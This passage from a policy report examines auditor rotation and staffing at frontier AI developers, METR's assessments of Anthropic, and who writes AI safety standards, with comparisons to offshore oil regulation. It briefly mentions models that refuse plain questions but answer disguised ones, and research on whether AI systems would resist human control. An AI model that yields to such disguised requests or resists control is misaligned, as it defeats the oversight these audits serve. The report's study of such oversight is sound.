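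ICCL is right about money, because an expert can sell shares or end a consulting contract before joining the panel. But a panel that needs people with experience of frontier models will have to manage ties that can't be undone, such as past jobs and friendships. The EU's rules allow for this, because the Commission can appoint one member to lead each task and two to contribute, and it takes conflicts into account when choosing them. It can keep someone away from a former employer's model without removing them from the panel.

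The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity under General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025). The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel assesses existing research and does not inspect companies, so new members don't need time to learn a developer's systems and departing members take no trade secrets with them. Rotation therefore causes little disruption, but for the same reason the panel's experience is weak evidence about whether auditors inside companies could rotate.

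### Are there enough people?

Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff a strong system of independent verification, such as the one proposed in Massachusetts. METR, a non-profit that assesses the most advanced AI models, has the same difficulty. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow to several times its size but could not find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff at the time and was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

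Suppose five developers each had a separate panel of 12 full-time auditors, who alternated between three years on the panel and three years away. Each seat would need two people, so each panel would need 24 auditors and all five would need 120. If the auditors instead moved to another of the five companies every three years, 60 would be enough. The table does not account for resignations.

| Arrangement | Auditors needed | Auditors who have worked inside a given company after 15 years | Companies each auditor has worked inside after 15 years |
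|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 60 | 12 | 1 |
| Three years on, three years off | 120 | 24 | 1 |
| A new company every three years | 60 | 60 | 5 |

Finding 120 auditors would be harder than paying them, since 120 is more than three times METR's entire staff. At METR's top salary, supporting the 60 who were away at any time would cost about $30 million a year, or $6 million per company. That is less than 0.2% of the average yearly AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act would count a developer among the largest.

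The harder question is what those 60 people would do for three years. If they worked for developers, they could come back with shares in those companies and loyalty to them. If they stayed out of the field, much of what they knew would be out of date by the time they returned. The same two groups would also keep replacing each other, so a company that disliked one group could wait for the other. Chinese audit partners who returned to former clients after a break tended to treat them more favourably.

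Reassignment avoids these problems but keeps the same 60 people in the field, so it would not correct any blind spot they shared. Developers might also object to an auditor who had just spent three years learning a rival's training methods.

Part-time seats would make recruitment easier. Twelve people each working one day a week would do as much work as 2.4 full-time auditors. METR used about that much labour for an 11-week assessment of Anthropic in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Academics could keep their university posts, so they would have less need for a job at a developer when their terms ended. But 12 people would have access to secrets instead of two or three, and each would take longer to get to know the company.

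### Models change faster than members

An auditor with a three-year term would see many models released and replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how quickly an assessment of risk can change. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

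This reduces one drawback of rotation, because detailed knowledge of last year's model loses its value whether or not the auditor stays. Knowledge of the company lasts longer. An auditor gradually learns who makes release decisions, which records are reliable and whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

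A panel could set shorter terms for members who run technical tests than for those who study governance. But the governance members would also spend the most time with the company's managers and staff, so the people whose experience is hardest to replace would be the most exposed to capture through familiarity. Having a second person at each important interview might reduce that risk without shortening anyone's term.

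Handovers would need careful timing too. If a term ended on a fixed date, a new auditor might arrive a week before a major release and have to rely on the developer's summary. It would be safer to let the departing auditor finish any review under way, with the successor working alongside.

### The company holds the evidence

METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free credits from them to run their models. It therefore has no audit fees to lose, but it needs access, which a company can refuse. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has much the same reason to please the company as an auditor that hopes to keep a client.

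METR got unusually good access at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. During the 11-week assessment, METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

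Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

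Anthropic's reason is plausible, but such redactions would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether rotation worked. Suppose a different team assessed the same period and concluded that progress had been only 1.3 times as fast. The first team might have been wrong, or the second might have been too trusting, and nobody could tell which without the redacted evidence. A later team should therefore see its predecessor's full evidence, even if the public cannot.

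The company could also limit what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Brundage and colleagues list computing allocation as something auditors may need to see. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, a new auditor may only read the same documents that were selected for the previous one.

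A panel with legal powers would be in a stronger position. On the EU panel, a member leading a task can request information from a provider if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it is, the Commission asks the provider for the information, and only the members working on that task may see it. The member's successor would have the same right to ask, whether or not the company liked them.

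Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account. He argues that METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Rotating the METR staff assigned to Anthropic would not remove those ties, because much of the organisation shares them.

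METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public. Its May review found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR had some relevant non-public information from an earlier review, which a new evaluator would have lacked. These criticisms make it hard to argue that repeated contact left METR unable to object, though a new team might have objected more. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because even a fully independent evaluator can do nothing once a company withdraws its access.

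### What would each design cost?

Rotation can be combined with other safeguards, which differ in how much they cost in expertise and security.

| Design | Main benefit | Cost in expertise | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Experienced members remain at every handover | Some members are always learning | People with recent secrets leave every year |
| Cooling-off period | Members cannot go straight to a developer | Some good candidates will refuse a seat | A departing member's secrets are older before a rival can hire them |
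| Random assignment | The company cannot choose a friendly auditor | The draw may miss the best specialist | More people need clearance in advance |
| Second auditor | Somebody may catch what the first auditor missed or left out | Takes scarce people from other audits | More people see the evidence |
| Permanent technical staff | Records and testing tools survive each handover | Loses the least knowledge, but staff may themselves be captured | Fewer people need full access |

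Security matters more here than in a pollution inspection, because AI auditors may learn how to train a powerful model or get round its safeguards. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by code names. Still, METR (2026) reported that in March someone stole a key that gave access to public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Each additional auditor or audit organisation is another target for attackers.

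Staggering terms is easy and would help most panels. On a 12-seat panel with three-year terms, four members would leave each year and eight would stay. With six-year terms, only two would leave each year. If the job took two years to learn, a third of the panel would still be learning at any time, compared with two-thirds under three-year terms. The FRONTIER Act does not set terms for its expert panels, which could be staggered from the start by giving some of the first members shorter terms.

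Six-year terms should not be renewable. A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever decides on renewals, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may prefer lenient experts. The EU's arrangement has this weakness because the Commission decides every two years whether each expert stays.

A cooling-off period would not prevent every conflict of interest over jobs. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a role there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A panel could go further by requiring members to report job talks with a company immediately and stop working on that company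 until the matter was settled. Public money could pay former members during the cooling-off period, which would make a longer period fairer to people who are not rich.

Independent assignment was part of the set of reforms that worked in Gujarat, but an AI panel would have fewer members to draw from. If only six members understood biological weapons and two of them had ties to the developer, the draw would be among four. A draw would still prevent the developer from choosing its auditors, and the panel could add an outside specialist if the members drawn lacked some of the expertise needed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations form consortia or subcontract work when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise.

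A second auditor should sometimes examine the same claim as the first. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but several evaluators provide a second opinion only where their work overlaps. Repeating a random tenth of the tests might be a reasonable compromise, since it would put pressure on the first auditor without requiring a second full team. Someone also has to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

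Permanent staff would make every other option easier because they could keep old models, test settings and working notes for the next auditor. But new members would depend on them for information, as they might otherwise depend on the company. If a permanent official writes the briefings, chooses the documents and handles conflicts of interest, that official's views can still shape the panel even when the experts rotate. The staff should also move between companies occasionally, and members should be able to read the original records.

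For the five developers in the example, a reasonable arrangement would be a small permanent staff and 60 auditors with single, staggered six-year terms. Each auditor would spend three years with one company and three with another, assigned by lot among those without conflicts. The panels would need ten new auditors a year, compared with 20 if they used three-year terms and let no one return.

### How would a panel know whether rotation was working?

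Counting the problems that new auditors report would not be enough, because they may look at different things from their predecessors, as new financial auditors in Europe did. There is also no accepted answer to check their findings against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature and that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would resist human control. If a new auditor reaches a harsher verdict than the last one, the reason may be a different method rather than greater independence.

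Planting errors would test more clearly whether auditors find problems. A regulator could arrange with a few people at a developer to put a mistake in the records, such as a biological test run on the wrong version of a model, and see whether the auditors noticed. The regulator would have to tell the auditors soon afterwards, before the mistake affected a release.

Such tests would take years to produce a reliable answer. Suppose long-serving auditors found eight of ten planted errors and newcomers found six of ten. Chance could easily explain that gap. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, a regulator would need about 80 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Five panels, each tested with four planted errors a year, would take about eight years to reach that total.

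It is easier to check whether auditors report what they find. Auditors could deposit their working notes with the regulator before the company saw a draft of the report. Reviewers who didn't know how long each auditor had served could then count how many problems in the notes were dropped or softened in the final report. If long-serving auditors dropped or softened more problems than newcomers, and the company had given no good reason for the changes, shorter terms would probably help. If both groups did so equally often, the cause would more likely be the company's control over access or publication.

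The panel could also choose by lot which members moved to a new company after three years and which stayed for a fourth. Random selection would avoid the weakness of many studies of financial auditing, where clients that change auditors differ from those that don't. During handovers, the departing and arriving auditors could write separate assessments of the same evidence before comparing them. The regulator should record how long newcomers take to get the documents they request, because a company that responds more slowly to them than it did to their predecessors could undo much of the benefit of a fresh auditor.

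## Who writes AI safety standards now?

AI companies write most of the detailed standards that their own frontier models have to meet. The main exception is the European Union's code of practice, which independent experts drafted, but it still lets companies propose how much risk is acceptable. In the United States, a plan for a standards body under government oversight stalled in 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning one without that oversight.

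| Text | Who writes it | Who adopts it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The developer | The developer's leaders | Voluntary at first, but some states can penalise a company that breaks its own framework |
| US government guidance | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The centre itself | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee of experts | National standards bodies, by vote | Voluntary, unless a customer or law demands it |
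| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, with input from companies and others | The European Commission and member states, which judge whether it is adequate | Companies choose whether to sign, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
| European AI standards | JTC 21, a European committee | National standards bodies, by vote | Voluntary, but following them creates a legal presumption of compliance |
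| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Undecided | Undecided |
| Stock exchange listing standards | The Long-Term Stock Exchange | The US securities regulator must approve them | Proposed only |

### The developers' own frameworks

The number of AI companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). An auditor who checks a company against its framework is using a standard the company wrote.

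The frameworks differ in what they promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable for following the framework | 12 |
| How the company will update it | 12 |
| How often the company will test its models | 9 |
| When the company would halt a release | 9 |
| When the company would halt development | 8 |
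| How testers will try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The last element matters a great deal for a biological test, because a model may refuse a plain question but answer a disguised one. Five of the 12 frameworks don't cover it. The frameworks from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all six elements, so the gaps are mostly at companies with less capable models. Some developers have no framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks for five American and British developers but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

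Companies can revise a framework much faster than a committee can revise a standard. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and the third in September 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) explains that international standards go through consensus-building and formal approval, and that committees review them only every few years. Speed is useful when a new model can do things that the old framework never mentioned, but a company can also use it to weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and explain any material change within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

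Safety frameworks were purely voluntary when companies began publishing them, but Illinois can now penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. A developer that commits to long trials with novices therefore takes on more legal risk than one that commits to a multiple-choice quiz, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend the quiz. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks.

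Companies also work on common methods through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as an industry-supported non-profit, founded in 2023, with an operating board made up of representatives of its member companies. The Forum can help members agree on how to run a test, but no member has to run it.

### Government guidance and an international committee

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models and publishes guidance on testing. It has no general power to make developers follow a standard. Companies give it access to models under voluntary agreements. Its guidance influences them mainly because its staff know the subject and other officials may later turn the guidance into rules.

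On 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a federal blueprint, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint calls for a lasting federal framework and a stronger CAISI, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. OpenAI also supports Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. The people who write those criteria have a good deal of discretion. If a standard requires "appropriate" testing, whoever decides what an assessor will accept as appropriate is in effect writing part of the standard.

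The best-known international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, wrote it. The committee's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, which nominate the experts who do the drafting. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

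Countries therefore cast the votes, but many of the experts work for companies, which can pay staff to attend years of meetings. The large developers take this work seriously. OpenAI's standards lead and staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined an official of India's standards bureau, who represented SC 42, on a panel about AI standards recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government AI institutes should also take part, because they have their own technical staff and can bring others together. The institutes would give the committee more experts who know frontier models but don't work for a company that sells them.

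ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. An outside certifier can check that the organisation does so. The standard sets no safety limits, such as how much help a model may give someone trying to cause biological harm, so a developer could meet it with a well-run process for biological risk and still set its own threshold far too high.

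### Europe's code and its late standards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more specific about frontier models. The AI Act sets out companies' legal duties in broad terms, and the code explains how to fulfil them. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They wrote three public drafts and a final version, and more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, could comment. The developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them a better chance than most participants to argue over details.

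The chairs finished the code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The Commission and the member states then judged it adequate, so companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

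Companies could lobby the chairs but couldn't vote on the text or veto it, so they had less control than they have over their own frameworks or over standards committees where industry experts hold many of the seats. The code still wasn't wholly independent of industry, because the chairs needed companies to sign it. A code that every large developer rejected would have been of little practical use. Requirements were softened between drafts, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this reflected good technical advice or the need to get companies to sign.

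Europe has a separate process for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the standards. National standards bodies send experts and vote on the results, much as they do at SC 42. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The committee's wording therefore carries considerable legal weight, although no legislature votes on it.

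In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. Industry experts could therefore outnumber everyone else in the drafting, even before counting academics with industry funding. This doesn't prove capture, because people who build AI systems know things that a standards committee needs to know, and companies often disagree with each other.

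The committee is also late. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, with several drafts still unfinished, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the deadline. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in its first national vote could skip the second. Skipping the second vote removes one of the stages at which an outsider could object. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have the standards they were supposed to follow.

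### One requirement in two texts

The wording on testing before release shows how much a standard depends on who writes it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is a useful comparison with the EU code because OpenAI also signed the code.

| | OpenAI's framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Once a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, its safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The company must find the model's systemic risks acceptable |
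| Outside testing | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and testers are available and it is feasible | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators |
| Who makes the decision | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | The company, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office |
| What the regulator receives | The framework itself gives no regulator a report | A report on the model's risks and tests, normally before release |
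| Who can change the text | OpenAI | The EU, through a review of the code |

If OpenAI had a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the company could decide under its own framework that its internal tests were enough. But the code would normally require it to bring in independent evaluators and use state-of-the-art methods, so a simple quiz would be hard to defend as a test.

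The two texts are closer on the hardest question, which is who decides how much risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, signatories base "go/no-go decisions" on whether they deem the risks acceptable. Each company writes its own framework under the code and proposes criteria for acceptable risk. The chairs therefore decided what a company must consider and document, but left the company to write the number or description that separates a safe model from a dangerous one. The difference is that the AI Office can challenge the criteria a company proposes under the code.

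The code also has more force. OpenAI could revise its framework to drop a test, and it has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If it left the code, it would still be bound by the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, while the maximum fine in Illinois for a developer's first violation of its own framework is $1 million. The Commission would have to show a breach of the act, not just of the code, and the size of the maximum fine is a poor guide to how often regulators will impose it.

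### From Hassabis's proposal to a stalled order

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could hold back a model without any agreed standard. Export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI significantly changed its model Sol at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Industry leaders complained that officials were deciding case by case, and some began asking for written rules.

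On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission oversight. The new body would examine models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

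In Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would develop its tests for cyberattacks and biological threats with government agencies and national laboratories. Industry would pay most of the cost. The Straits Times quotes him as saying this funding was needed "to attract world-class technical talent" and to provide enough computing power for large-scale tests. Developers would fund the body but not formally control it. Its independence in practice would depend on who appointed the board, whether a company could withhold its money, and how strong federal oversight was.

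Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the plan. Within a week, news emerged that the Trump administration was considering a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

Claims Journal reports that the administration's version would have given both AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards, because banks were worried about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Banks could be a useful counterweight to AI companies, since they would suffer from an attack and don't profit directly from releasing the model, but they have less reason to care about biological weapons or to know much about them. It was unclear which tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC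 would oversee.

The White House drafted an executive order. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation, and the order stalled (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives a more general explanation, that the draft lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives' objections could have persuaded officials.

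李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. The three companies had asked for some public oversight and, if this account is right, the government told them to write the first draft of the standards themselves.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to launch their joint body without government oversight by the end of the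 year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

The authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before companies release their models
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

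The third task could affect the text of the standards most. A common standard would at least make different developers' test results comparable. But the three founders' frameworks already cover all the elements in METR's comparison, so a standard that required only those elements would change little for them. It would matter more to developers whose frameworks cover fewer elements, if they joined.

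The fourth task, deciding which auditors are qualified, would give the companies influence over their own auditors. A developer could choose any auditor on a list that SAFA, the developers' own organisation, had drawn up. Strict qualifications could keep out incompetent firms, but they could also keep out a competent firm that the companies found troublesome, unless somebody outside the industry could hear an appeal.

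Stan notes that reports of the plan did not set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. Without any, it could publish a strict biological test but do nothing if a member ignored it. The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to do enough, according to 李. They want to add more tests to CAISI's, but the authority and CAISI have no agreed division of labour.

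It is also unclear which developers would be included. The authority would write the criteria that determine which models need an assessment, and the first round is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, which users can download and modify. Meta could be covered later if its models became capable enough. Leaving out a large developer makes the standards easier to agree on, but the choice of threshold could favour the founders. A low threshold would impose costs on smaller rivals that had no part in writing the tests, while a high one would exempt fairly dangerous models.

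The choice of leaders could affect the authority's independence as much as its rules could. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and earlier a partner at the investment firm a16z. 李 lists others under discussion for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

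The possible scientific advisers have closer ties to the work. One is Beth Barnes of METR, whose organisation could well want to qualify as an auditor under the rules the authority would write. Another is Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the authority had launched. It was still a plan with a provisional name, and its most important details came from unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The companies could still add government oversight or settle on something weaker.

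### Other proposals since September

Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord five days after the report on SAFA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board might eventually give an industry standard some public supervision, but if it can only advise, it would be a weak substitute for a regulator that can reject a standard.

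A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would take the writing of safety standards away from companies altogether. Federal science, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, following the way the government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would check the safeguards from inside the companies.

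Officials would then have to define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous for ordinary safeguards, which both the EU code and the company frameworks leave to developers. Six months is a short time to do this. Laboratory safety levels draw on decades of experience with particular germs, whereas an AI model's abilities may change with the next release. The agencies would probably have to begin with rough levels and revise them often.

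The newest proposal comes from the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE). On 1 December, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reported on a filing that would require yearly independent examinations of, and public reporting on, companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. Eric Ries founded the exchange to encourage companies to plan for the long term, and its listing standards already reflect that aim, according to LTSE.

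An exchange needs SEC approval to adopt such a rule. When the same exchange wanted listed companies to publish policies on long-term strategy, it filed the text with the SEC on 25 June 2019, and the SEC published it for public comment about two weeks later in its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019). If the SEC opens formal proceedings, its decision can take up to 240 days after publication. The AI standards will probably follow the same route, so a decision may not come until well into 2027.

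If the SEC approves the standards, a public regulator will have reviewed the text and will be able to make the exchange enforce it, which SAFA's plan lacks. But the standards may apply to very few companies, because a listing standard covers only those that list on that exchange. A frontier developer that disliked the yearly examination could list on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange instead.

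## What happened when industries wrote their own safety standards?

Of the industries compared here, nuclear power in the United States did best at setting its own safety standards. An accident at one plant threatened every utility, a public regulator could shut plants down, and the body that set the standards did no lobbying. Offshore oil did worse. Its main lobbying group wrote standards that became federal rules, and these left large gaps. Engineering committees try to prevent capture by limiting the seats any one interest can hold, but in 1971 two officers of such a committee still used a boiler code against one company's competitor.

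| | Offshore oil before 2010 | Nuclear power after 1979 | Boiler safety in 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard | The American Petroleum Institute | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the utilities, on top of federal rules | Volunteers on an engineering society's committee |
| Who could block it | Reluctant companies, because the institute worked by consensus | Utility executives collectively, through the institute's board | The committee, although one officer could interpret the standard alone |
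| Who checked | Federal inspectors | Engineers from the institute and other utilities, as well as federal inspectors | Almost nobody checked the interpretation |
| What happened | A blowout exposed gaps in the rules | Plants became much safer and more reliable, for several possible reasons | A rival lost customers and sold its assets for salvage |

### Offshore oil: a lobbyist's standards become law

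The American Petroleum Institute (API) lobbies for the oil and gas industry and also writes technical standards that companies use around the world. The Interior Department, which regulates drilling in federal waters, turned many of these standards into regulations. One reason was that the industry could pay engineers far more than the government could. But this meant that weaknesses in an API standard could carry over into federal rules.

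In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and spilling about five million barrels of oil. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) concluded that lobbying by the American Petroleum Institute (API) had compromised its work on safety standards. API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because those rules could also make it more expensive. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could easily meet, rather than the industry's best practice.

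Consensus helps explain how this can happen. Suppose nine companies test their cement thoroughly and a tenth does not. If all ten have to accept the standard, it will probably allow what the tenth company already does.

Federal rules were weakest on some of the decisions that mattered most at Macondo. Cement should keep oil and gas from escaping up the well, but there were no meaningful regulations on how to cement a well or test the cement. No regulation covered the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. Halliburton, the cementing contractor, had prepared cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without a passing result. A rule requiring one might have stopped them, but it might not have prevented the disaster, because the companies on the rig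 communicated badly and made several other mistakes.

In the early 2000s, API also opposed a broader reform, the regulator's attempt to make every company adopt a safety management system. Many of the same companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea, and API had published a voluntary guide to managing safety across a whole operation, Recommended Practice 75, in 1993. Its lobbyists helped keep the guide voluntary until October 2010, when the Interior Department made safety management systems compulsory and wrote the guide into the regulation.

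The commission also noted that deaths per hour worked between 2004 and 2009 were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so the commission blamed differences in regulation and company culture. Deaths at work, however, are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but it still had a series of major accidents because it paid more attention to workers' personal safety than to failing equipment.

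API replied that the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry after reviewing one incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). One blowout is weak evidence about hundreds of standards, but the commission also relied on API's record of opposing new rules and on criticism from inside the industry. The commission listed 79 accidents in the US Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well.

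### What changed offshore

After the disaster, the government created a bureau whose only job was offshore safety. The commission wanted the industry to add its own safety institute, separate from API. Instead, API founded the Center for Offshore Safety and put its standards arm in charge, according to ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create center for offshore safety*. That arm had separate funding, and outside auditors were to check the companies. But five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) still called for an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role. It suggested separating the centre from API and making every offshore company join. API still lists the centre among the programmes it manages.

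The fullest review of the reforms, the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), found real improvement. The industry had updated more than 250 safety standards, and companies responsible for two-thirds of offshore production were active in the centre. Equipment rarely failed when companies maintained it and used it as intended, which the National Academies credited partly to the industry's technical standards.

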